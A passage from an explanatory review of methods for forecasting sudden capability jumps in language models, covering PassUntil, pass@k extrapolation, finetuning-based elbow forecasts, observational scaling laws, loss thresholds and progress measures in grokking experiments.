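Lucky successes also affect very low pass rates. Some film titles are common words that even tiny models sometimes write by chance, and success on those problems barely depended on model size. The team removed 9 of the 50 Emoji Movie problems for this reason.

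### The cost of rare successes, and tasks out of reach

If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the first success takes 100,000 attempts on average. The forecaster has to repeat this sampling for every such problem and every small model. Hu and colleagues capped it at 10,000 attempts per problem on HumanEval and 100,000 on the other tasks. For the 41 remaining Emoji Movie problems, a single model could therefore generate up to 4.1 million answers. The 3/n limit still applies at the cap, so after 100,000 failures the true success rate could be as high as about 0.003%.

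PassUntil also needs an automatic way to recognise success. Unit tests do this for code, but there is no equivalent for a business plan or a new scientific idea. The team suggests that a stronger model could act as judge. It would have to pass wrong answers less often than the small model produces right ones. If the judge wrongly passes one answer in 1,000 and the true pass rate is one in 100,000, the answers it passes will include about 100 wrong ones for every right one.

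The method also excludes multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, which hides small gains. Forecasts for tasks where models score at chance need other evidence, which the next section covers.

The team tried eight BIG-Bench tasks with artificial rules, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On three of them, one or both of the two smallest models never succeeded, even at the cap of 100,000 attempts. On the other five, the pass rate rose faster than the fitted law allows, a pattern the team calls "accelerated emergence". The team fitted curves to these results afterwards but did not forecast them.

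The many-step explanation of jumps doesn't account for this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step of a task follows their law, the whole task improves more slowly than the law predicts as models grow, because the slowest-improving steps increasingly determine the overall rate. They suggest instead that a model contains several *circuits*, parts of the network that each carry out a computation, and that any one of them may solve the task. Their only evidence is that a formula based on this idea fits the curves well, and they call their own test superficial.

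If the suggestion is right, though, it creates a problem that better measurement cannot solve. Suppose there are four models, each ten times larger than the last. One circuit gives them pass rates of 0.1%, 0.4%, 1.2% and 2.9%. A second circuit starts much lower but improves faster, with a pass rate of about one in 10 million on the second model, 1.8% on the third and 37% on the fourth. A forecaster with only the first two models will see the first circuit's successes and forecast 2.9% for the fourth. Even millions of attempts would hardly reveal the second circuit, because its rare successes would be lost among the first circuit's.

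### More attempts by the same model

Since 2025, several groups have tried to learn more from small samples. Most predict what one model will do with more attempts. This helps a developer who has tested a model a few hundred times and is about to release it to millions of people, but it doesn't predict how the next model will perform.

The chance that every attempt at a single problem fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averages over whole benchmarks often improve more slowly, along a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed that this happens when a benchmark has enough problems with tiny pass rates, which the model keeps failing long after it has solved the rest. The forecast therefore depends on problems whose pass rates are too low to measure. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues count the problems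 with no successes, then choose a smooth distribution of pass rates that puts that many problems below the lowest measurable rate, which is one success in all the attempts at a problem.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) improved on this in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* by fitting a distribution directly to the counts of successes and spending more attempts on the hardest problems. They forecast success with up to 1,000 attempts per problem and checked the results against 10,000 real attempts per problem. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They could not check pass rates below one in 10,000. Their method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not cover a system that learns from its failures.

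All such forecasts depend on the assumed distribution. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, a 2026 reply to this work, proves that results from a fixed number of attempts per problem don't determine the success rate for a larger number, even with unlimited problems. For example, a 1% success rate with one attempt per problem is consistent with two very different models. One has a 1% chance of solving each problem, so 100 attempts per problem would solve about 63% of them. The other always solves 1% of the problems and never solves the rest, so 100 attempts would still solve only 1%.

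In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely a model is to give an unwanted output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, in response to each of many queries. They use the ten riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the probability for the riskiest query in a much larger set. In most of their misuse experiments, they read the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model. This avoids the 3/n limit, because that probability can be far too small for sampling to detect, but it misses answers that give the same information in different words.

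Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some were far off. The team also assumed that later queries would resemble those in the test, which may not be true when attackers change tactics.

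### A larger model

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) returned to OpenAI's question of how well a larger model will do. They tested Pythia, a public family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, on 128 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K and 128 competition problems. They fitted curves to the results of the models trained with less compute and checked the forecasts against the model trained with the most. That model already existed, so this was a backtest.

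On GSM8K, forecasts from compute became reliable only when the fit included a model within a factor of about 100 of the target model's compute. For success within 10,000 attempts, the factor was about 30. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tried predicting pass rates from the probability a model assigns to a reference solution. The fitted constants were far more stable on GSM8K, but the forecasts were about as accurate as before.

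These distances are shorter than the factor of 1,000 in the GPT-4 forecast. OpenAI had the advantage of models trained for the purpose, and it had sorted its problems by difficulty. The curves may also be of little use for predicting how models trained in other ways will perform. The Pythia curve for single attempts on GSM8K levels off at a pass rate of roughly 14%, however much compute one adds. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K, using step-by-step reasoning and after training on some of the benchmark's practice problems.

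## Benchmark tasks at chance level: what smaller models reveal

PassUntil can't help with multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, on which weak models all score around 25%. A finer score doesn't always help either. When Charlie Snell and colleagues scored models by log-probability instead of accuracy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they still found jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

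When smaller models score at chance on a task, extrapolating their scores fails, as Wei and colleagues argued. Two methods published in 2024 therefore use other measurements of those models. One measures their performance after training them on the task itself, and the other uses their scores on other tests.

### Training small models on the task

*Finetuning* means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that it brings the jump forward. A model that is too weak to beat chance when it sees only a few worked examples in a prompt may beat it after finetuning, and the more finetuning data it gets, the weaker it can be to start with. The team's forecast follows this relationship back from a lot of finetuning to none:

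1. Collect checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training, and note the pretraining loss of each. All of them should still score near chance from a prompt.
2. Finetune each checkpoint on random subsets of the task's training examples, from the full set down to a few hundred, and measure its accuracy.
3. For each amount of data D, find the loss E at which accuracy starts to rise. The team models accuracy as A·max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss. Accuracy stays at B while the loss is above E, then climbs in a straight line. E is the *elbow* of this curve.
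4. Fit a formula for how the elbow moves with the amount of data, E(D) = k(log D)^α + C.
5. Extend the formula down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the forecast elbow for a model without finetuning.

In an invented example, suppose α is 1 and finetuning on 8,000, 2,000 and 500 examples puts the elbow at losses of 2.50, 2.40 and 2.30. Each fourfold cut in data lowers the elbow by 0.10. Going from 500 examples to the five in a prompt is a 100-fold cut, equivalent to about 3.3 more fourfold cuts, so the forecast elbow is about 1.97. This forecast extrapolates over a 100-fold range of data from measurements that cover a 16-fold range.

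The team tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to six to nine checkpoints of the smallest model and checked the forecast against the two larger ones. Besides MMLU and CommonsenseQA, they used GSM8K and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the actual elbow (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

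| Task | Forecast elbow (nats) | Actual elbow (nats) | Longest lead in compute | Successes with late checkpoints left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times | 3 of 4 |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times | 2 of 4 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times | 1 of 4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times | 0 of 4 |

All four main forecasts met the criterion, which is good evidence that results from models scoring near chance can be used to predict where a jump will come. To see how early they could have made each forecast, the team repeated it four times, leaving out the last checkpoint, then the last two, three and four. The lead is the compute of the first checkpoint past the elbow divided by the compute of the strongest model in the earliest successful fit.

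These leads are short compared with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute but covered only problems that small models sometimes solved. The full version of GPT-3 had about 13 times as many parameters as the next largest version, so a method that forecasts four times ahead could have missed a jump between the two. Ten of the 16 forecasts made with checkpoints left out failed, some by more than 2 nats.

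The margin of 0.1 nats is also wide in terms of compute. Meta trained all its Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, and going from 13 billion to 34 billion parameters lowered their loss by about 0.1 nats. If OpenLLaMA behaves similarly, a forecast could count as a success and still be wrong by a factor of about 2.6 in compute. The team also gave a 90% interval for each elbow, and the actual elbow fell outside it on both MMLU and CoLA. Two misses in four are weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

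Small changes in the finetuning data can also make a forecast much less accurate. Snell and colleagues drew two random subsets of each size. On CommonsenseQA, the forecast was off by 1.56 nats when they used only the first subset of each size and by 0.04 when they used only the second. They also compared several formulas for the elbow on these same four tasks, where they knew the answers, and a version with D in place of log D did worse. Someone forecasting a new task would have to assume that the best-performing formula still applies. Because the checkpoints for each fit came from a single pretraining run, they couldn't measure how much the elbow varies between seeds.

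The team made one forecast without knowing the answer. On the difficult coding problems in APPS, the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04%, and the one with 70 billion solved 0.16%. After finetuning all three, the team predicted that performance would start rising sharply at about 325 billion parameters if Meta trained larger models on the same data. The interval around that estimate ran from about 250 to 500 billion, or from 225 to 830 billion with a different way of estimating uncertainty. The team couldn't check the forecast because the 70-billion-parameter model was the largest Llama 2 model.

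The method needs a set of examples to finetune on, which is a serious limitation for an ability that nobody has yet demonstrated or thought to test. Snell and colleagues also warn that finetuning may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills. They don't know why finetuning moves the elbow. It might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability already there. In either case, the finetuned small model can do the task, so for a safety team worried about people finetuning public models, the ability has arrived before the forecast date.

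### Predicting one test from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 public models from 21 families without training any of their own. They gathered the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a few numbers can summarise all eight scores. The researchers found these numbers with principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gives extra weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Together the three account for about 97%.

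The next step is to predict a model's score on some other task from its three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃. The team used the formula

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They estimated the constants from weaker models and then applied the formula to stronger ones.

To make the curves easier to read, Ruan and colleagues expressed each model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. On the published curve for answering questions in Persian, one of the jumps Wei and colleagues had listed, the score is about 2% at the level of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 16% at ten times that compute, and 66% at 100 times. Someone who tested only a few models, spaced far apart, would see a sudden jump. Ruan and colleagues argue that this explains some of the published jumps, since earlier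 studies often had about five models spread over many orders of magnitude.

By default, the team fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which took 8.4 × 10^22 operations, and held out the other 30. The test tasks were answering questions in Persian, unscrambling words, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. On the held-out models, the formula's mean squared error was much lower than that of forecasts from training compute. When the team varied how many models they held out, forecasts from the three components clearly beat those from both compute and model size in seven of eight comparisons. These baselines are fairly easy to beat, because some model families get far more capability than others from the same compute.

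On the two arithmetic tasks, many models in the fit already had nearly perfect scores under the default cutoff, which made the forecast trivial. The team therefore lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value and dropped GSM8K from the base benchmarks, because its word problems may already test arithmetic. Both changes made the test harder, which counts in the method's favour. But the team could choose a suitable cutoff only because they knew where the jump was. When they later chose a separate cutoff for each of three tasks, the cutoffs ranged from 8 × 10^21 to 84 × 10^21 operations. A forecaster working before the jump wouldn't know which cutoff suited her task.

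The larger difficulty is that some of the models in the fit scored above chance. Ruan and colleagues describe these models' performance as "only slightly above random", and that slight rise determines where the curve takes off. If every model scored zero, a curve that takes off at ten times the compute would fit as well as one that takes off at 1,000 times. When the team extended the method to newer, harder benchmarks, they chose ones on which some existing models already beat chance, and raised the cutoff to include more of those models.

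The method also depends on base benchmarks that cover the relevant skill. On transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where Wei had found a kink even in the loss, the forecast didn't quite match the trend. The team suspects that none of its eight benchmarks tests that skill well. A new ability unlike anything in the benchmarks would probably cause a similar problem.

In May 2024 the team published its fitted formulas and promised to test them on future models. By September it had 20 new models to test, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up well on the four tasks where performance had jumped, but were somewhat off for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning. Because the formulas were published first, this tested prediction in advance, unlike most of the evidence on jumps. However, the formulas need a new model's benchmark scores as input, so they can't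 be used until the model has been built and tested. They relate general capability to performance on a task, but don't predict how capable the next model will be.

To forecast a model's performance before training it, a developer would also have to predict its components from compute. This is plausible because, within a family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. But forecasts from compute within a single family were less reliable. The team tested them on two non-arithmetic tasks for the Qwen1.5 family and two arithmetic tasks for the OPT family, and the forecasts for each family were accurate on only one of its two tasks.

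### How many tasks follow a simple law

Successful forecasts on a few tasks don't show how often forecasting works. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked for a base rate in results that Samir Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks. Gadre's team had proposed that a score follows the law y = a·exp(cx) + b, where x is the loss on validation text, which is text set aside for measuring models. The score is then a straight line when plotted against exp(cx), and a forecaster can extend the line. Lourie's team sorted the tasks into six patterns:

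| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls |
| --- | --- |
| Predictable | It improves and stays close to the straight line |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-shaped curve better than the straight line |

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. The tasks came from well-known benchmarks and the models were trained on standard collections of text, so this wasn't an unusual set of cases.

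The 39% is best read as the share of tasks in one large study that a simple straight-line law described reasonably well, not as a success rate for forecasts. Lourie's team judged how well the law fitted results they already had, and a law can fit existing models closely and still fail on the next one. The figure may also understate how many tasks are predictable, because they counted S-shaped curves as irregular, and Ruan's team successfully forecast several curves of that shape. The trendless group is hard to interpret because a task on which no model has started to improve looks the same as one on which no model ever will. Lourie's team gives no numerical rule for sorting the tasks, so another team might sort them differently.

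Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure their loss on the same validation text. Lourie's team compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two collections of mostly web text, using a question-answering task called CoQA. When loss was measured on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores sooner as loss fell. The order reversed when loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, although the models and their scores were the same. A claim that a task becomes solvable at a certain loss therefore means little unless it specifies the text on which the loss was measured.

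Changes to the test can matter as much. The team compared ten tasks found in both Gadre's results and a 2025 study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, and highlighted three on which the trends differed. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean law in Magnusson's. The two groups used different model designs and prompts, and Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models appeared to show no trend because they covered too narrow a range of losses, while Gadre's covered a wider range and showed one.

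All this evidence comes from two existing projects, which might share a bias that Lourie and colleagues missed. They also limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques might make these laws more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a later paper by Lourie, Cho and two researchers at Meta, provides some support for this. It studies hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how large a step the network takes at each update. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no usable law even for pretraining loss, but with 256 combinations the models followed one accurately. Some of the irregular results on the 46 tasks could therefore come from poorly tuned models, although the experiment didn't test this.

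### Loss thresholds

There is also strong evidence that loss determines ability when other training conditions are fixed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. Models with the same pretraining loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, provided they shared the same text source, tokenizer and architecture. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a particular value, even when measured with continuous metrics. Snell and colleagues also found that all three sizes of OpenLLaMA followed the same curve on each task when performance was plotted against loss, both before and after finetuning.

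In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined which of these conditions most affect how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on others and on tasks. The pretraining data determined that relationship, while model size, training settings and how text was split into tokens generally made little difference. Even replacing a transformer, the usual design for language models, with the quite different Mamba design had a limited effect.

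This makes a loss threshold useful to a developer who keeps the same data and changes other things, but much less useful for comparing companies or for a developer who improves the data with each new model. For example, the second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on a different mixture of text from the first, and its MMLU scores started to rise at a loss of 2.32 on C4, compared with 2.23 for the first. That gap is nearly as large as the 0.1 nats that Snell's team allowed for error. The second version also split text into tokens differently, which could explain part of the gap, because the loss is an average per token. Snell's method correctly predicted which version's scores would rise first, but it needed a separate set of finetuning runs for each.

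Scores can be hard to forecast from loss even if loss determines ability, so these findings don't contradict the 39%. Two models with the same loss can have the same score even if nobody knows what models with a lower loss will score. Suppose 20 models with losses between 2.6 and 2.0 all score 25% on a four-option test. They fit the rule that equal loss means equal ability perfectly, and they would fit it just as well whether scores start rising at a loss of 1.9, at 1.5 or never.

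*Small-Scale Experiments* accepts both findings, holding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". Its authors tested the first part of this claim on two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale the signals passing through the network. On several tasks easy enough for small models, both designs fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss. They conclude that, with the data fixed, researchers who want to improve a model can simply aim for lower loss. A model that reaches a given loss with less compute will also gain the abilities that appear at that loss with less compute. This does not help researchers predict which abilities those will be.

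Once one model crosses a loss threshold, we know the threshold's value, at least for other models trained on the same data. Before then we have to estimate it, and Du and colleagues point out that extrapolating the scores of models with higher loss doesn't work. Of the methods described here, only Snell's is designed to estimate the value while every model is still near chance, and its longest lead was a factor of 4.3 in training compute.

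Even with a correct value, we would still need to predict when a model will reach it. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted the law for pretraining loss several times, each time to a fresh sample of training runs. The fits agreed closely near the data but diverged further away, largely because they gave very different estimates of the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Suppose the loss is now 2.0, an ability appears at 1.8, and the removable part of the loss halves with each tenfold increase in compute. If the irremovable part is 1.70, the ability needs about 40 times as much compute. At 1.75 it needs about 210 times as much, and at 1.80 no amount is enough.

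All these loss thresholds mark where scores first rise above chance, which can be far from where an ability becomes reliable enough to matter. On GSM8K, three of the checkpoints Snell's team used were already past the elbow but scored below 3%, while always giving the most common answer in the training set would score 2.6%. To predict when a model will be good at school mathematics, a forecaster also needs to know how steeply scores rise after the elbow. Snell and colleagues chose their straight-line model to locate the elbow and didn't try to forecast that rise accurately.

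## Parity and modular addition: internal measures built from the finished solution

The forecasts described so far use what models write or the probabilities they assign. In small networks, researchers can also inspect the weights during training. Two well-known experiments of this kind found steady progress inside a network long before its answers improved. Both concern jumps within a single training run, so they are more relevant to early warnings than to forecasts across model sizes.

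### Finding a few hidden bits

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a task called sparse parity. Each example is a random string of n bits, and the label says whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The same k bits matter in every example, but the network has to find them. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A network that has found only two of the right bits still does no better than chance, because the third flips the label half the time.

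Networks of many designs solved small versions of the task. In almost all of them, the error stayed at chance for a long time and then fell rapidly. Every update used fresh examples, so the networks couldn't improve by memorising. Finer scoring removed the plateau for GPT-3's sums, but it doesn't remove this one, because the loss is already a continuous score and also looks flat.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think that training makes gradual progress toward the right bits, rather than searching at random until it hits on them, which would leave no progress to detect. Out of a million trials, none finished much faster than usual, whereas a random search would sometimes find the bits early. They also prove, for some simplified cases, that the average update pushes slightly harder on the weights of the relevant bits than on the others. Training keeps amplifying that difference.

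Their equations for an idealised network show how gradual growth in the weights can produce a sudden gain in accuracy. The network multiplies three weighted sums, each over its own group of bits, and exactly one bit in each group matters. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If they all start at 1, each equals 1/(1 − t), where t is the training time elapsed as a share of the time the error takes to reach zero. Suppose each group also contains 100 irrelevant bits, whose weights stay at 1. The accuracies are then roughly as follows.

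| Share of training time passed | Weight on each relevant bit | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 52.8% |
| 90% | 10 | 65.9% |
| 95% | 20 | 93.5% |

After 80% of the training time, the relevant weights have grown fivefold, but accuracy is still below 53%. With longer inputs, the network spends a larger share of training at near-chance accuracy.

Anyone who knew this growth law could forecast the jump, because the reciprocal of the relevant weight falls linearly, reaching 0.5 halfway through and 0.2 after 80% of the time. The error reaches zero when the reciprocal does. A test of about 250,000 fresh strings would also help, since it could just barely detect the halfway accuracy, which is only 0.2 percentage points above chance.

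Ordinary networks don't follow such a simple law, and reading the relevant weights requires knowing which bits matter. The researchers knew because they had set the task. But they also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which a monitor could compute without knowing those bits. This measure grew gradually during the plateau and distinguished a network that was learning parity from one training on noise.

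Someone monitoring the network would still have needed a reason to choose this measure. The team chose it because their theory of parity implies that early changes in the weights carry information about the hidden bits. A monitor would also need to know how large a change signals an approaching jump, and that may depend on the network's design. The team calls these experiments preliminary.

A monitor also couldn't safely extrapolate the training time from easier versions of the task. On short strings, the time grew as a power of the string's length, but on longer strings it grew faster than that power law predicts. Parity is an unusually easy case for a monitor, because ordinary linear algebra can find the hidden bits when the labels contain no errors. The monitor could therefore solve the task before the network does, which isn't possible for a capability that people don't yet know how to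 produce by other means.

### How a small transformer adds on a clock

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that they trained to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 = 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training included *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The network quickly learned the training sums but did badly on unseen ones. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

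The team examined the trained network's weights and worked out how it adds a and b:

1. It places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine.
2. It uses the standard trigonometric identities to combine these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. Going once round the circle brings you back to the start, so the network never has to subtract 113.
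3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The cosine is largest, at 1, when c is correct.
4. It adds up these cosines over several frequencies, which the team calls *key frequencies*, and favours the answer with the highest total.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network in the main experiment used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of these from its output raised the loss significantly. The loss fell by 70% when the researchers removed everything else, which is strong evidence that they had understood the network's method correctly.

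They then used this understanding to define two measures, which they applied to copies of the network from earlier in training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the trigonometric method starts to work. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the trigonometric method for sums it had memorised.

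| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network therefore builds its trigonometric method well before the jump. Its performance on unseen sums improves suddenly only during cleanup, when weight decay removes what it had memorised. Excluded loss starts rising about 8,000 epochs before that, which would give someone monitoring this measure plenty of time to act.

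But the team could calculate excluded loss only because they already had the finished network. They needed it to discover the trigonometric method and identify the five key frequencies. Someone monitoring training at epoch 3,000 with the same weights but without that knowledge would not have known which parts of the output to remove. Reverse-engineering the network also took a lot of manual work.

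### Using the measure on later runs

A measure found in one run can still be used as a warning in later ones, but this is harder because the key frequencies change with the seed. In four further runs of the same experiment, each network used only three or four key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Neither shared any with the first network, so a monitor who reused the original five would have tracked the wrong frequencies.

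Nanda and colleagues mention a way around this in a footnote. There are only 56 distinct frequencies, so a monitor can calculate excluded loss for each and take the largest value. The resulting curves looked broadly similar to the originals. Because this version doesn't require the run's own finished network, a monitor can track the trigonometric method's development during a new run on the same task, once someone has discovered the method.

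Some evidence suggests that this would work beyond a single setup. Every network the team trained with weight decay that learned to generalise used some version of the trigonometric method, including two-layer networks and networks that added modulo 53 or 109. The team also plotted one run without weight decay, which never generalised. Its excluded loss didn't rise, so the measure didn't raise a false alarm, but one run is far too few to estimate how often false alarms would occur.

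The measure is less useful for predicting when the jump will happen. All five runs of the main experiment had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The researchers say they have no general way to predict the timing. In terms of the four conditions, they had a measure and could see its trend, but they didn't know the threshold.

The need for a finished example is a bigger problem for safety. If the concern is the first appearance of a dangerous capability, a measure that researchers can build only after a network has acquired it comes too late to warn of it. Nanda and colleagues think researchers could plausibly reduce this problem by working out a mechanism in small models and using it to design measures for larger ones. That works only if a small model can already do at least part of the task and the larger model does it in a similar way.

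### Fifty epochs of warning

A measure can also fail when researchers know the solution exactly. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted the measures from both earlier experiments to a task they call parity matching. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 47 as input and must classify whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). It trains on 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs, some of them repeated.

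The correct answers form a checkerboard when written into a 48 × 48 grid. Lin and Wang could therefore define restricted loss from the rule itself, by keeping only the checkerboard pattern in the network's output, without using anything from a finished network. This should have been a favourable case for the measure.

In all four runs they examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau, which lasted thousands of epochs. It began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss did. They recorded test results every 25 epochs at that stage, so this lead is about two readings.

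The measures based on Barak's work did no better. The network's overall distance from its initial weights levelled off early in training, and the checkerboard pattern in its last hidden layer grew only when the test loss was already improving. However, Lin and Wang measured distance as the total change across all weights, which could hide growth in a few important ones. Barak's team had tracked the largest change in any single weight. Lin and Wang's result is therefore stronger evidence against restricted loss than against Barak's measure.

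They did find an earlier sign of change by intervening in training. At a chosen epoch, they copied the network and raised or lowered the copy's weight decay by 1% to 5% for 500 epochs. They then restored the original setting and recorded when the copy learned to generalise. They tested ten different changes in weight decay at each starting point.

Early in the plateau, the size of the change to weight decay had no consistent relationship with how soon a copy generalised. Later in the plateau, the more the team raised weight decay, the sooner a copy generalised, and the more they lowered it, the longer the copy took. This pattern was in place about 4,000 epochs before the original network reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs. The network had clearly changed while its test accuracy was still at chance.

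The method would work poorly as an alarm, however, because you have to train the copies until they generalise to learn whether they respond in order. A monitor who made ten copies at epoch 5,500 would get the answer only after the copies jumped, and would have learned of the jump just as quickly by letting the original run continue. The method therefore detects the change 4,000 epochs after it happens, which gives the monitor no lead time.

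The method also takes a great deal of compute. In the example run, which reached 95% accuracy at epoch 9,625, the team trained 3,310 copies from 331 starting points. If the copies generalised at about the same time as the original network, training them took roughly 1,700 times as many epochs as training the original. A monitor could test fewer starting points, but would still have to wait for the copies to train. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a detectable change exists, which might help someone find a way to measure it with less compute.

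### Which runs the test covers

Lin and Wang trained models on parity matching 1,000 times with different seeds. Only 177 runs reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs within 10,000 epochs. Of these, 105 also had a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs followed by a fairly sharp rise. Lin and Wang used the first 30 of the 105 for the weight-decay experiment and four to measure restricted loss.

This selection makes sense for studying how a jump happens, but it limits what the results can show about monitoring. Restricted loss gave little warning in four runs chosen for their long plateaus and sharp rises, but it may give more warning in the 72 successful runs that the team excluded. The selection also leaves out the 823 unsuccessful runs, where any false alarms would occur.

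With so many unsuccessful runs, even a modest rate of false alarms would make an alarm less reliable. Suppose an alarm goes off in all 177 successful runs. If it also went off in 10% of the unsuccessful runs, about 68% of its alarms would be correct. If it went off in half of them, only 30% would be.

Selection is less of a concern for the weight-decay effect, because Lin and Wang found the same kind of ordering in 16 runs of modular addition, using every seed they tried. They also found it in sparse parity, though only 24 of 508 runs there met their criteria.

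### Signals that need no known solution

Some measures don't require a finished solution. The simplest is the overall size of the weights. In Nanda's modular addition, it fell smoothly while the trigonometric method was forming, thousands of epochs before the jump. In Lin and Wang's parity matching, it stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the plateau and began a lasting decline only when the test loss was already improving. Someone who had learned to rely on this measure in modular addition would have missed the jump in parity matching.

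In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for a sign of later generalisation much earlier in training. They noticed that the loss tends to oscillate in runs that later generalise. Their method records the training loss over the first 400 steps, filters out the slow trend and measures how strong the remaining oscillations are. In one example, a network memorised its training data within 300 steps but took about 7,000 to generalise, so a prediction at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps in advance.

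The method is meant to predict whether a network will generalise, so that researchers can stop unpromising runs and save computing time, but it doesn't predict when this will happen. To forecast timing, the team fitted a separate curve to completed runs of the task, without using the oscillations. In that curve, the number of steps needed falls as a power of the share of the data used for training.

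The evidence for the oscillation method is fairly weak. Notsawo's team trained networks with many combinations of learning rate (the size of each update) and weight decay. They mapped the strength of the early oscillations across these combinations, and separately mapped accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. The two maps looked similar, but a visual comparison doesn't measure how many jumps the method would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

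The learning rate and weight decay could also explain much of the match, because networks generalised most often when both were small, and both can affect oscillations. A forecaster might then do just as well using the settings without the loss curve. A better test would keep the settings fixed and change only the seed. The team notes that high learning rates can increase oscillations without leading to generalisation, so strong oscillations alone aren't a reliable sign that a network will generalise.

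Notsawo and colleagues counted every run that generalised as grokking, even if there was no long delay after memorisation, so some of their correct predictions may concern runs with no hidden progress to detect. They would also have marked a network as a failure on their map if it needed 12,000 steps to generalise.

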